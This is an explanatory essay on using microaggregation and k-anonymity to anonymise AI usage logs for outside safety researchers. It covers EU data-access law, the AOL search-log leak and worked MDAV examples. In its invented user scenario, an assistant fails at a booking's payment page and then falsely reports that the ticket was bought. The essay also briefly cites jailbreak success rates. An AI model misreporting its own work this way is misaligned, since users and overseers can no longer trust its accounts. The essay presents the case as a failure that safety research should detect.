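# Can microaggregation make AI usage logs safe to share with outside safety researchers?

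## Why would AI companies share usage logs, and what would make a release safe?

A usage log records what people typed into a deployed AI system, what the system replied, which tools it called, the time, the account and device used, and which safety filters were triggered. AI companies keep these logs to run, police and improve their products. Outside researchers who study the harms of AI would like to use them too, but sharing them could compromise users' privacy, because people tell chatbots things they tell hardly anyone else. Microaggregation, which statisticians developed for survey data, is one possible solution. It puts similar records into groups of at least k and releases one typical record per group, so that outsiders can't identify the person behind any single record.

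### What a log holds

Aoife, an invented user, is a 34-year-old veterinary nurse who lives in Ennis, in the west of Ireland. On Monday morning she pastes in an email from her landlord, address included, and asks the assistant to write a firm reply about the damp. On Tuesday she uploads a blood test and asks what a raised prolactin level means. Late on Wednesday she asks how to get into a locked phone. The assistant refuses, and a safety filter marks the exchange as possible stalking. She replies that it is her own old phone, and the assistant helps. On Friday she tells it to book a train to Dublin. It opens a browser, fills in the form, fails at the payment page four times and then falsely reports that she has a ticket.

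The log of that week contains all of this text, along with metadata. *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, divides the metadata into two kinds. One describes the conversation: timestamps, session identifiers, the model version, errors, refusals, breaches of the usage policy, and whether the user asked for a fresh answer. The other describes the user: an account identifier, the device, and the location. Nicholas left the user data out of his proposals because it makes re-identification too easy. But without an identifier that stays the same across sessions, safety researchers can't tell whether the person the assistant refused on Wednesday tried again on Thursday.

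Some facts about a user's situation and intent are missing from any log. Aoife's log doesn't show whose phone it really was. Nicholas gives the example of a user who wants an email asking for an overdue payment, which could be a phishing scam or an awkward note to a business associate.

### The case for access

Outside researchers mostly study AI systems by writing hostile prompts and examining the responses. This reveals what a system can get wrong, but not how often it goes wrong with real users, and risk depends partly on how often. Nicholas's best example concerns elections. In early 2024 testers found that leading chatbots misstated election law and sent voters to the wrong polling places, and Google soon stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering election questions anywhere in the world. Only Google had data on how many people asked such questions and what they asked, so outsiders could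 not tell whether the ban kept more people from false information than from true information.

Logs would also show how misuse unfolds turn by turn. The nearest public evidence at the time came from WildChat, a free front end to OpenAI's models whose users agreed to donate their conversations. Its makers found, as Nicholas reports, that people who tried a publicly available jailbreak prompt (a text written to get a model to break its safety rules) succeeded 70% of the time. Logs could also reveal harms that nobody thinks to test for. Journalists and health officials could see children eating laundry pods, a craze that Nicholas links to TikTok, because it happened in public, whereas a chatbot would give equally strange advice in private, to one person at a time.

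The argument is stronger now than it was in 2024 because of agents, which are AI systems that act through tools as well as answer questions. Aoife's phantom train ticket is a failure that looks like a success in the final message, so a researcher has to compare that message with the tool calls to find it.

Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, list access to user logs as an unsolved technical problem. They want logs for building tests that resemble real use and for tracing effects across sectors of society, and they note that a court may need them when someone comes to harm. They also raise a complication that Nicholas sets aside. Many people reach an AI model through another firm's app, and it is unclear which firm should then provide the data, or whether doing so would expose how the app works.

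Besides protecting users' privacy, companies had reason to withhold logs because they can embarrass a company and help its rivals. Nicholas cites a Berkeley team that trained an open model on 70,000 conversations ChatGPT users had shared online. The model cost about $300 to train and reached about 90% of ChatGPT's quality by the team's own estimate, which used GPT-4 as the judge.

Nicholas wrote in 2024 that no major AI company had publicly shared chat logs with outside researchers, or even meaningful summaries of use, and in 2025 Reuel and colleagues still knew of no provider that had made its interaction data widely available. Nicholas's claim about summaries is now out of date. OpenAI runs a public data initiative called Signals, and promises dashboards, quarterly updates and downloadable de-identified datasets. The October 2026 edition, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), draws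 on a sample of messages from July 2024 to September 2026 and covers only accounts that individuals manage for themselves.

Anthropic concedes in *Enabling independent research* that the analyses labs publish often answer the labs' own questions, and that public datasets lean towards casual use. In spring 2026 it therefore ran a pilot that let outside researchers choose the questions. The partners were researchers at Stanford, at Oxford and at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Each used an in-house Anthropic tool, which sorts conversations into clusters, to analyse its own sample of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from April and May 2026. According to the appendix, the conversations came from consumer plans only, and Anthropic staff read every cluster output by hand before a partner saw it, checking for privacy and safety risks among other things. In both programmes,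 outsiders receive summaries, and the record of a single user's week stays inside the company.

### What European law now requires

Sharing will soon no longer be purely voluntary for OpenAI. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, places its heaviest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission, in *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. The Commission reasoned that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that meets the Act's definition of a search engine because it responds to prompts partly by searching the web. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, ChatGPT is the first generative AI service in this tier. The additional duties apply from January 2027, and the Commission and the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún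 na Meán, will supervise them.

Article 40(4) of the DSA, reprinted in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, requires a designated service to give vetted researchers access to data for studying systemic risks in the EU and the measures against them. Those risks include illegal content and harm to elections, public health, minors and mental well-being. Researchers apply to a national regulator, not to the company. They must show that they belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interest, disclose their funding, need the data they ask for, can keep it secure, and will publish their results free of charge. If they qualify, the regulator of the country where the service is established sends the company a reasoned request. The company then has 15 days to ask for changes, which it can do only if it does not have the data or if access would create significant vulnerabilities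 in its security or in the protection of its trade secrets. In both cases it must propose an alternative.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure and gives individual-level histories of what users saw and did as an example of data researchers may request. The regulator sets the conditions case by case and can require a secure processing environment, where researchers work on the data without taking a copy away. Commercial considerations do not justify an automatic refusal. The Act therefore allows a few people to work with identifiable records under supervision, and data-protection law applies to those records throughout. A company that wants to reveal less could offer grouped records instead, and the regulator would have to decide whether they are sufficient for the research.

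Progress under Article 40 has been slow on other services. Applications opened on 29 October 2025, and the regulator has 80 working days to respond, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025). PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that applicants in Germany had withdrawn six of the first eight applications by the end of 2025. Paragraph 12 gives researchers quicker access to data that anyone can see on a service's interface, and Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* tells them to check first whether such data would meet their needs. It may be enough for studying a social network, but chatbot conversations are private, so paragraph 12 gives researchers access to very little of what a chatbot service holds.

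A bigger doubt is whether the designation covers ChatGPT's chat function. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) cites a Politico report that most conversation is not covered. A request to name the candidates in a local election should fall under the Act, while a discussion of whom to vote for may not. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the matter is more open. The decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and the Act also requires OpenAI to assess risks from "related systems", which could include the chat function. But two facts they report support the narrow reading. The 159.1 million users that OpenAI declared are users of search, and the Commission's designation of Snapchat covered the social network but not the messaging service. The question matters a great deal for safety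 research because, on the narrow reading, no vetted researcher could demand Aoife's exchange about the locked phone, which involved no web search.

### Why removing names is not enough

Twenty years ago, researchers made the same demand of AOL, then one of America's largest internet companies. Academics badly wanted search data, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The Curse of Dimensionality*, whose author became AOL's first chief privacy officer after the company's attempt to provide it went wrong. In August 2006, AOL published 20 million queries that 650,000 people had typed over three months, replacing each username with a random number. *Anonymizing Unstructured Data* (Motwani and Nabar, 2008) recounts how this failed to protect one user. User 4417749 had searched for businesses and services around Lilburn, a town in Gwinnett County, Georgia, and for relatives with a surname that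 only 14 people in the county had. *New York Times* reporters soon identified her as Thelma Arnold, aged 62, and could then read everything she had searched for in those three months.

Her queries didn't have to contain her full name, because the place and the surname together were enough to identify her. Privacy researchers call such attributes quasi-identifiers, meaning that they don't identify anyone on their own but can single someone out in combination. For example, Motwani and Nabar cite an estimate that date of birth, sex and postal code together identify 87% of the US population. A confidential attribute is a fact the user would want hidden, such as an illness or a flagged request.

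Two kinds of disclosure are then possible. In identity disclosure, an outsider learns which released record belongs to a known person. In attribute disclosure, an outsider learns a confidential fact about a known person, with or without finding that person's record. The standard defence against identity disclosure is k-anonymity, which requires every record in a release to have the same quasi-identifier values as at least k−1 others. The table shows four invented users, starting with Aoife, in a release with k = 2.

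| User | Quasi-identifiers in the log | Quasi-identifiers as released | Safety flag (confidential) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34, Ennis, veterinary nurse | 30–39, Munster, animal care | Possible stalking |
| 2 | 38, Tralee, dog groomer | 30–39, Munster, animal care | None |
| 3 | 52, Sligo, teacher | 50–59, Connacht, education | Drug purchase |
| 4 | 57, Galway, school secretary | 50–59, Connacht, education | Drug purchase |

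An outsider sees only the last two columns. A neighbour who knows Aoife's age, town and job finds two rows that fit her and cannot tell which is hers, or whether she is the one with the flag. A colleague of the Sligo teacher also finds two matching rows, but both have the same flag, so the colleague learns the teacher's flag without knowing which row is the teacher's. K-anonymity has prevented identity disclosure in both groups, but attribute disclosure only in Aoife's.

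The table also makes the method look better than it is, because it keeps quasi-identifiers and confidential facts in separate columns. Motwani and Nabar point out that search queries can't be separated this way, because the same words both identify the user and reveal private information. This is even more true of chat logs. Aoife's blood test is confidential medical information, and it also identifies her to anyone at the laboratory. Motwani and Nabar therefore required a user's whole set of queries to be identical to those of k−1 others. That condition is far stricter than matching on age and region, and they had to relax it, first to single keywords and then to keywords on one topic, because hardly any two people search for the same things.

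### Three legal tests

EU data-protection law offers a usable standard for how much protection is enough, because it stops applying once data is truly anonymous. The best-known guidance on when that happens is a 2014 opinion by the Article 29 Working Party, the group of national data-protection authorities that later became the European Data Protection Board. The opinion lists three risks to check in a release: that someone could single out a person by isolating their records, link two records about the same person within or across datasets, or infer a fact about a person, with significant probability, from the other values in the data. The working party considers a technique robust if it rules out all three. Otherwise, the remaining risk needs a thorough assessment.

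A company that shows only that its logs are k-anonymous, meaning every group has at least k members, passes one of the working party's three tests. The working party accepted that k-anonymity prevents singling out, because k people share the same values. Linking becomes harder but remains possible, since an outsider can still match group to group, and when k is small, a guess at the right person has a good chance of being correct. The working party also said that k-anonymity gives no protection against inference when everyone in a group has the same confidential value, as with the teacher and the secretary in the table.

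The EU's Court of Justice has since ruled that whether data is personal can depend on who receives it. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that winds up failing banks, had collected comments from the shareholders and creditors of a collapsed Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who polices the EU's own institutions, objected that the Board had never told the commenters about Deloitte. The Court held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expresses it. It also held that coded data may not be personal in the hands of a recipient who has no reasonable means of working out who is behind the codes. But the duty to tell people who will receive their data is judged from the position of the organisation that collects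 it, at the time of collection.

Under the ruling, a company could argue that grouped logs are anonymous to a university team that has no means of tracing anyone, even though the company keeps the originals. But it would still have to tell its users about the researchers, and the argument weakens with each additional person who gets the file. The law may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed adding a recipient-dependent test to the legal definition of personal data, but in February 2026 the European Data Protection Board and the Supervisor urged legislators to reject it. The three questions from 2014 are useful under either reading, and the ruling adds a fourth about who is able to do these things.

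### Who might attack a release

The least threatening potential attacker is a curious researcher with authorised access. They have signed a contract and have a career to lose, so the main danger is that they recognise someone in the logs. For example, a sociologist who grew up in Ennis might read about a veterinary nurse there with a damp flat and think she knows who it is. Vetting reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, and Nicholas warns, in discussing data that users donate, that people acting in bad faith could pose as researchers.

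Someone who obtains a leaked log is not bound by any agreement, has unlimited time, and can match the log against other data, including stolen customer lists. Contracts and secure rooms stop protecting users once a log leaks, leaving only the protection the company built into the records themselves. This is the main reason grouping matters even when the intended readers are few and trustworthy.

The public is the hardest attacker to protect against, and the one AOL's users faced. Among millions of readers, some will know the target personally and already have a piece of the log. Aoife's landlord, for example, wrote the email that she pasted in on Monday. If its text survives in the release, he could search for one sentence of it and find her conversation, then anything else that the release links to the same user.

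## How does microaggregation make records indistinguishable?

Microaggregation comes from business statistics, where deleting names protects hardly anyone because two firms rarely have the same turnover and everybody in an industry knows which firm has the largest. Statistical offices already had a rule that a figure could be released if it covered at least k contributors and none of them dominated it. The chapter *Microdata* in the *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2024) gives this rule as the rationale for microaggregation. In a paper for a 1992 Statistics Canada symposium, Defays and Nanopoulos proposed applying the rule inside the data file. An office would put similar firms into very small groups and replace each firm's figures with the group's averages. Researchers would still receive one row per firm, but each number in it would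 be an average across several firms.

*Masking Microdata Using Micro-Aggregation* (Defays and Anwar, 1998) traces the basic idea to earlier work on a tax model at the US Internal Revenue Service. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, tried the method on its Community Innovation Survey of firms (Defays, *Protecting Micro-Data by Micro-Aggregation*, 1997). Early versions put exactly k records in every group except perhaps one. *Practical data-oriented microaggregation for statistical disclosure control* (Domingo-Ferrer and Mateo-Sanz, 2002) required only that each group have at least k records, so that group sizes could vary with the distribution of the data.

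Computer scientists, meanwhile, were pursuing k-anonymity mainly by making values vaguer or deleting them. Domingo-Ferrer and Torra (2005) connected the two lines of work in *Ordinal, Continuous and Heterogeneous k-Anonymity Through Microaggregation*. If a company microaggregates all the quasi-identifiers together, the records in each group share the same quasi-identifier values, so the file is k-anonymous.

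### Choosing the groups

For numbers, the typical value of a group is its mean, so the only hard part is forming the groups. Good groups contain records that were already similar, because their mean is then close to the original values.

To state this exactly, write xᵢⱼ for record j in group i, x̄ᵢ for the average record of group i, and x̄ for the average record of the whole file. The task is to divide n records into groups of at least k so that the within-group sum of squares is as small as possible:

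SSE = Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖xᵢⱼ − x̄ᵢ‖²

The double bars stand for straight-line distance, so SSE is the sum of the squared distances between the records and the averages that replace them. The total sum of squares, SST, uses x̄ in place of x̄ᵢ and measures how much the original records varied. The information loss is SSE divided by SST. It is 0% when the records within each group are identical and 100% when the whole file forms a single group.

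*Contributions to Privacy in Web Search Engines* (Erola Cañellas, 2013) adds an upper limit of 2k members per group. The limit doesn't make the averages less accurate, because splitting a larger group into two groups of at least k leaves the records at least as close to their new averages as to the old one.

With a single attribute, the best grouping is easy to find. Once the values are sorted, the best groups are always runs of neighbours, so the computer only has to choose where to cut. Hansen and Mukherjee showed in 2003 that this amounts to finding the shortest path through a network, which takes time proportional to n. With two or more attributes, the records have no natural order and the problem becomes NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that always finds the best grouping and stays practical as the file grows. Checking every possibility is impractical even for small files,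 because there are about 1.2 billion billion ways to divide 30 users into groups of three. Practitioners therefore use heuristics, which find a good grouping quickly but don't guarantee the best one.

### MDAV on nine users

The standard heuristic is MDAV, short for Maximum Distance to Average Vector. Statistics Netherlands' μ-ARGUS software includes it, and researchers still use it, for example on electricity customers in *Forecasting Anonymized Electricity Load Profiles* (2025). It works from the edges of the data inwards:

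1. Compute the average of all records that are not yet in a group.
2. Find the record farthest from that average. Call it r.
3. Find the record farthest from r. Call it s.
4. Form one group from r and the k−1 records nearest to it, and another from s and the k−1 records nearest to it.
5. Repeat while at least 3k records are left. If between 2k and 3k−1 are left, form one more group around the record farthest from their average and put the others in a final group. If fewer than 2k are left, they are the final group.

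Starting at the edges of the data makes sense because unusual records are the hardest to place. If they were left until last, they would be grouped with one another even if they were far apart.

The table shows nine invented users of an AI assistant before and after MDAV with k = 3. The quasi-identifiers are the number of sessions per week and the share of messages sent after midnight. Outsiders would see only the last three columns, with the rows shuffled.

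| User | Sessions (original) | After midnight (original) | Sessions (released) | After midnight (released) | Main topic (released unchanged) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5% | 4 | 6.3% | Coding |
| B | 4 | 8% | 4 | 6.3% | Cooking |
| C | 5 | 6% | 4 | 6.3% | Homework |
| D | 14 | 20% | 15 | 22% | Coding |
| E | 15 | 24% | 15 | 22% | Legal |
| F | 16 | 22% | 15 | 22% | Coding |
| G | 22 | 70% | 23 | 74% | Self-harm |
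| H | 24 | 74% | 23 | 74% | Self-harm |
| I | 23 | 78% | 23 | 74% | Self-harm |

The average user has 14 sessions a week and sends 34.1% of messages after midnight. User I is farthest from this average, at a squared distance of 2,007, followed by H at 1,691. User A is farthest from I. Grouping I and A with their two nearest users gives GHI and ABC. The remaining users, D, E and F, number fewer than 2k, so they form the final group.

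The information loss is only 0.6%. In the group DEF, whose average is (15, 22), user D contributes (14 − 15)² + (20 − 22)² = 5, E contributes 4 and F contributes 1, for a total of 10. ABC adds 6.7 and GHI adds 34, so SSE is 50.7, which is 0.6% of the SST of 8,124.9. MDAV also found the best grouping in this case, because any group that mixed users from different parts of the table would add more than 50.7 by itself. The averages of the whole file don't change either, so a researcher who adds up the released sessions gets the true total of 126.

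The choice of units affects these figures. The after-midnight column accounts for 93% of SST only because percentages range more widely than session counts, so it has far more influence on which users count as similar. Domingo-Ferrer and Torra therefore standardise each attribute first, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and convert the results back afterwards. Standardising the nine users' data does not change the groups, and the loss is then about 0.8%.

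These nine users are unusually easy to group because they fall into three tight clusters of three. With k = 4, MDAV produces one group of four and one of five. It again groups user I with H and G, but the nearest remaining user is E, who has 15 sessions a week and sends 24% of messages after midnight. The release would show E sending 61.5% of messages after midnight, which is the group's average. Information loss rises from 0.6% to 29%.

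*Multivariate Microaggregation of Set-Valued Data* (Imran-Daud, Shaheen and Ahmed, 2022) criticises fixed group sizes for this reason and proposes letting the similarity of the records determine each group's size. That would help a file with natural clumps of five and four, which groups of exactly three would split, but it would not help E, because k = 4 rules out any group of three. *Microdata* also argues that, outside special cases, variable sizes improve the groups too little to justify the extra computing.

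Real files can lose a lot of information even at k = 3. An example in *Microdata* has 11 small companies, with floor area and number of employees as the quasi-identifiers. One company has 12 employees and 50 square metres, but the release lists it with 33 employees and 322.5 square metres because the other three companies in its group are much bigger. The information loss across the file is 34%, even with the best possible grouping.

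MDAV is also slow on large files. Its running time for n records grows in proportion to n²/k, according to *t-Closeness through Microaggregation* (Soria-Comas, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2015). For a million users and k = 10, that is on the order of 100 billion steps, and ten times as many users would take a hundred times as long. A large AI company would probably have to split its users into blocks and run MDAV on each, which would make the groups somewhat worse where the blocks meet.

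### What the one-in-k guarantee covers

Suppose a colleague of user E knows that E has about 15 sessions a week and sends about a quarter of messages after midnight. The closest values in the release are 15 and 22%, which three rows share. The colleague can't tell from those two columns which row is E's, so a guess has a one in three chance of being right. In general, an attacker who knows only the attributes that the company averaged can link a known person to the correct record with probability at most 1/k.

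That condition is hard to meet. If the colleague also knows that E mostly asks about legal matters, only one of the three rows fits, because the company released the topics unchanged. The guarantee therefore depends on the company's list of quasi-identifiers, and Domingo-Ferrer and Torra admit that any attribute can belong on that list, depending on what other data outsiders have. For their own method, they assume the list is known.

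The guarantee also assumes that each record belongs to a different person. This is normally true of a survey, but a usage log has one record per conversation or per message. If a company grouped conversations, one heavy user could supply all k records in a group, and the group would not hide that user. To prevent this, the company has to combine each user's activity into one record before grouping, or count distinct users instead of conversations when it checks group sizes.

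Microaggregation does not guarantee protection for attributes that the company leaves unchanged, so a reader who can place someone in the group GHI learns that person's main topic. Domingo-Ferrer and Torra overlooked this in 2005 when they wrote that once a dataset is k-anonymous, "disclosure is no longer possible". In 2015, Soria-Comas and colleagues, including Domingo-Ferrer, acknowledged that attribute disclosure can still happen.

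The averages also reveal information. Someone who knows only that E has 15 sessions a week can look up the matching rows and conclude that E sends about 22% of messages after midnight, close to the true figure of 24%. This isn't a breach under k-anonymity, which assumes the attacker already knows the quasi-identifiers. But low information loss means that the averages are close to the true values, so a company should not rely on averaging to hide a sensitive number.

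The old statistical rule also banned groups in which one member dominates, which k-anonymity does not. Suppose three users have 2, 3 and 400 sessions a week. Their average is 135, and anyone who knows that the group contains two light users and one very heavy one can work out the heavy user's figure almost exactly.

### Which attributes to average

A company can average only the quasi-identifiers, as in the table, or every attribute. Averaging only the quasi-identifiers keeps the confidential attributes exact, which a safety researcher would want. The release still shows that three heavy users who write at night mostly talk about self-harm. But anyone who can use the topics to pick out a row can still do so.

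Averaging every column makes the rows in a group identical, so E's colleague gains nothing from knowing about the legal questions. Topics can't be averaged, so the usual substitute is the most common value in the group, which would change E's topic from legal to coding. A, B and C have three different topics, so the company would have to break the tie arbitrarily. Only two or three of the nine users' five topics would remain, and rare topics would be the most likely to disappear. This is a serious defect for research on misuse, because misuse is rare.

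Domingo-Ferrer and Torra measured how the loss grows with the number of averaged attributes. They ran MDAV on 1,080 records with 13 numerical attributes from a US population survey. Their loss score, where higher is worse, averages five measures, including changes in individual values and in the correlations between attributes.

| Attributes averaged | k = 3 | k = 6 | k = 9 | k = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
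| 6 | 3.5 | 5.2 | 7.0 | 7.4 |
| 13 | 19.6 | 31.1 | 34.7 | 35.5 |

Going from 6 attributes to all 13 damaged the data far more than quadrupling k did, because it is much harder to find records that are similar on 13 attributes than on 6. A usage log can have hundreds of attributes, not counting the text of the conversations, so a company that wants usable numbers has to keep its list of quasi-identifiers short. However, an attacker may know any of the attributes left off that list.

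Microaggregation produces k-anonymity only if the company groups all the quasi-identifiers at once. Grouping each column separately loses very little information, because the best neighbours in a single column are always close, but it doesn't guarantee k-anonymity. For example, a user with few sessions, nearly all of them after midnight, would be grouped with light users in one column and with late-night users in the other, and the combination of the two averages might occur in only one row. *Microdata* warns that the disclosure risk of this method is high.

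Soria-Comas and colleagues mention another alternative, leaving the quasi-identifiers exact but breaking their connection to the confidential attributes. Readers would see the true figures for D, E and F, and separately that the group's topics were coding, coding and legal, but not which topic belonged to whom. This distorts the data less than averaging does, but it would let an outsider confirm that a particular person is in the file, which averaging makes harder.

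### Generalisation and suppression

The older ways to reach k-anonymity are generalisation, which replaces a value with a broader category, and suppression, which removes a value or a whole record. Tagliavia and Ghilezan (2026), in *A-COMPASS*, illustrate both with the records of ten electricity customers. They replace every age above 80 with 80, which they count as suppression, and generalise the postal codes by deleting the last two digits. Every customer then shares an age and a postal area with at least one other.

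Generalisation does more damage to the nine users' data than microaggregation does. Suppose the company puts sessions into bands of ten and after-midnight shares into quarters. A, B and C share one combination of bands and D, E and F share another, but user I, at 78%, is in the top quarter while G and H are in the one below. Dropping user I would still leave G and H in a group of only two. The company could merge the quarters into halves, which would put G, H and I together. If it did this for the whole column, users A to F would also end up in a band twice as wide, 0–49% instead of 0–24%, although their groups were already large enough. If it did this only for the users who need it, the column would mix quarters and halves, which is awkward to analyse. Microaggregation avoids both problems, and an unusual user like user I affects only the averages of their own group.

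Generalisation also turns numbers into labels. A band of 0–49% doesn't show whether most people in it are near the bottom or the top, whereas an average of 6.3% does. And somebody has to choose which categories to merge. Domingo-Ferrer and Torra point out that an attribute with c categories allows 2^c − c − 1 possible merged categories. For a list of ten topics that is 1,013, and most of them make no sense.

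Generalisation does have one clear advantage, which is that its values are true. User B does send between 0 and 49% of messages after midnight, whereas the microaggregated figure of 6.3% is false. A researcher who treats averaged rows as real people will make mistakes, and with k = 4 would have made a bad one about E. Microaggregation is also less suitable for attributes without any order, such as topic or country, because the most common value in a group is wrong for everyone who had a different one.

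The experimental evidence is less favourable to microaggregation than these arguments suggest. In *k-Anonymity in Practice*, Slijepčević, Henzl and colleagues (2021) tested how k-anonymity affects classifiers, programs that learn to predict a category from other attributes. They applied four generalisation algorithms, one of which also suppressed records, to four public datasets, with k from 2 to 100, and trained four kinds of classifier on the results. Performance generally fell as k rose, but the size of the drop varied widely. When classifiers used census records of 45,222 Americans to predict who earned more than $50,000, three of the four algorithms reduced performance only slightly, even at k = 100.

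The most robust algorithm was Mondrian, which repeatedly cuts the file in two at the median of the attribute with the widest range, and stops when any further cut would make a group too small. Even with Mondrian, performance sometimes dropped sharply. On a file of 830 mammography results, this happened at k = 59, where the algorithm had completely blurred the shape of the lesion.

Slijepčević and colleagues then ran a version of MDAV on the census data, using six attributes. At k = 2, its accuracy was slightly below Mondrian's. It fell rapidly over roughly the next 20 values of k and ended up near the accuracy of a program that always guesses the more common income class. Mondrian's accuracy stayed level or rose slightly. This is surprising because four of the six attributes were numerical, and microaggregation is supposed to work especially well on numbers.

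It also conflicts with a 2018 study by Rodríguez-Hoyos and colleagues, who found that microaggregation had no significant effect on classifiers. On the same six attributes, accuracy in the 2018 study started close to the 84.6% obtained with the original data and declined steadily without collapsing. Slijepčević and colleagues could not find out why two versions of nearly the same algorithm performed so differently, because Rodríguez-Hoyos and colleagues had not published their code or all their settings. They did rule out the 2018 study's conversion of categories such as marital status into numbers as the explanation, because it gave much the same poor result as their own treatment.

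Another of their findings supports using averages. They first gave the classifiers generalised numbers as text labels, such as "1–5", and the classifiers did badly when k was small. They then replaced each band with its midpoint, so the Mondrian that beat microaggregation was already releasing one typical number per group. The comparison was therefore mostly between two ways of forming groups, and the groups with the smallest distances were not necessarily the most useful. SSE gives every standardised attribute the same weight, but a classifier depends heavily on the few attributes that predict the answer, and it loses accuracy when those are blurred. An AI company therefore can't judge a grouped log by its information loss alone. Before releasing the log, it would need to run the researchers' intended analyses on both the original and the grouped version.

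## Can conversations be averaged like numbers?

MDAV could group the nine users in the last example because session counts and percentages are numbers. A computer can subtract one user's numbers from another's to measure how far apart they are, and it can average a group's numbers. Microaggregation always needs both a distance between records and a typical value to release in place of a group's records, and free text doesn't provide either. *Using search results to microaggregate query logs semantically* (Erola and Castellà-Roca, 2013) gives the example of "Freddie Mercury" and "Queen singer", which share no words but refer to the same man. Conversations also can't be added together and divided to get a mean.

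The closest tested precedent is work on search logs, mostly the AOL queries from 2006. Search queries, like chats, are free text linked to a user, but most are only a few words long, so they should be easier to group than conversations.

### Grouping search histories

In 2012 Navarro-Arribas, Torra, Erola and Castellà-Roca published a method for running MDAV on search logs, which Erola Cañellas describes along with two successors. The method treats all of a user's queries as one record. It compares two words by counting the letter insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. The distance between two queries combines these counts with differences in length, time, the website the user clicked on and its rank in the search results. To compare two users, the method finds the closest match for each query in the other user's log and uses the worst of these matches,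 so one odd query can greatly increase the distance between two otherwise similar users. It gives equal weight to this worst match and to the difference in how many queries the two users made.

The typical value is a new log that all members of the group share. The method fills it with real queries from each member, in proportion to how many they made, and picks the queries so that frequent ones stay frequent. It averages the times and ranks, and shortens web addresses to the part they have in common.

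The four researchers tested this on 1,000 randomly chosen AOL users with 55,666 lines of log. They measured privacy by the share of the information in a user's original queries that the released log reveals. This was about 50% at k = 2 and 10% at k = 10, close to 1/k. They measured loss by the change in the variety of a user's queries, which was 10% at k = 3 and 50% at k = 35. They recommended k = 3 and considered a profile that was 40% exposed well enough protected.

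Both measures make the method look better than it is. Even when average exposure is only 10%, the exposed part may include a user's surname. The loss measure compares only how varied the two logs are, so replacing a user's log with a stranger's equally varied log would count as no loss. Erola Cañellas later used a stricter test, which checked whether users fell into the same clusters in the released logs as in the originals. By that measure, this method and three other grouping methods lost between 40% and 85%, with k no higher than 7.

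The method also relies on spelling, which is a poor guide to meaning. Flu belongs with hypertension and golf with football, but a program that compares word lengths would group flu with golf. The second version therefore looks up each word in the Open Directory Project, a catalogue of websites that people sorted into nested topics, and groups the users who share the most topics. Because it looks up words one at a time, it treats "water sports" as "water" and "sports".

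The third version looks up whole phrases. It defines the distance between two catalogue entries a and b as

δ(a, b) = (|T(a) ∪ T(b)| − |T(a) ∩ T(b)|) / |T(a) ∪ T(b)|

where T(a) contains the entry a and every broader topic above it. "Swimming and diving" and "windsurfing" both come under water sports, which comes under sports. The two entries have four topics between them and share two, so their distance is (4 − 2)/4 = 0.5. The distance between two users is the average distance from each query to the closest query in the other user's log. If one user searched for diving and the Mediterranean, and another searched once for windsurfing and twice for the Mediterranean, the five distances are 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the average is 0.2.

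The third version builds the group's log by finding the group's most central topic and taking the topics closest to it from each member. It then replaces each topic with a random real query on that topic from anywhere in the dataset. In Erola Cañellas's comparison, this version lost the least information at every k from 2 to 7. An attacker who held the original logs could match about as many users as with the other grouping methods.

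Heavy users still dominate the shared log, because each member contributes their number of queries divided by k. If three users made 10, 20 and 270 queries, their shared log would have about 100 queries, about 90 of them on the heaviest user's topics.

More seriously, all three versions release real queries word for word. Thelma Arnold once searched for homes sold in a named subdivision of Gwinnett County. If the program drew that query, it would appear in the release. Grouping breaks up her history, but it doesn't hide a query that points to her by itself.

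Milani Fard and Wang (2010) avoided this by releasing no queries. They reduced each AOL user's searches to a set of nouns and arranged the nouns in a tree using WordNet, a dictionary that links words to more general ones. The typical value of a group is the most specific set of terms that each cover something in every member's set. For example, {orange, beef} and {apple, chicken, beef} become {fruit, beef}. Orange and apple become fruit, beef stays, and chicken is dropped because the first user has nothing left to match it.

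The information loss from replacing a word with a broader term is the share of the tree's other end terms that readers can no longer tell apart from the original word. In a tree of eight foods, three of them fruits, replacing the name of a fruit with "fruit" gives a loss of (3 − 1)/(8 − 1) = 2/7 for each user. Deleting a word gives a loss of 1. The program starts with the users who have the longest sets and adds each remaining user to whichever of ten candidate groups would then have the lowest loss.

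Milani Fard and Wang tested this method on 53,058 users, who had about 21 terms each, with k from 5 to 15. It lost up to 30% less information than the best earlier method, but the advantage shrank as k rose and as the data became sparser. Many of the terms it kept were near the top of the tree and too general to show much about what anyone searched for.

### Releasing only what many people typed

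*User 4XXXXX9* (Adar, 2007) proposed a simpler rule that releases a query only if enough different users made it. This rule doesn't require measuring distances or computing averages, because everyone in a group typed the same text.

Adar's version doesn't require a list of past queries. The search engine encrypts each query by splitting it into pieces, and stores one piece each time someone makes the query. The user's identity determines which piece is stored. Readers can decode the query only once the log holds t different pieces, which requires at least t users. A credit card number that only one person searched for therefore stays unreadable.

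Removing rare queries discards most of the log. About 90% of the distinct AOL queries appeared only once, and removing them leaves 46% of the log. Removing every query that appeared three times or fewer leaves 31%. These figures are based on how many times each query appeared. A rule based on how many users entered it would remove more, because some people repeat their own queries.

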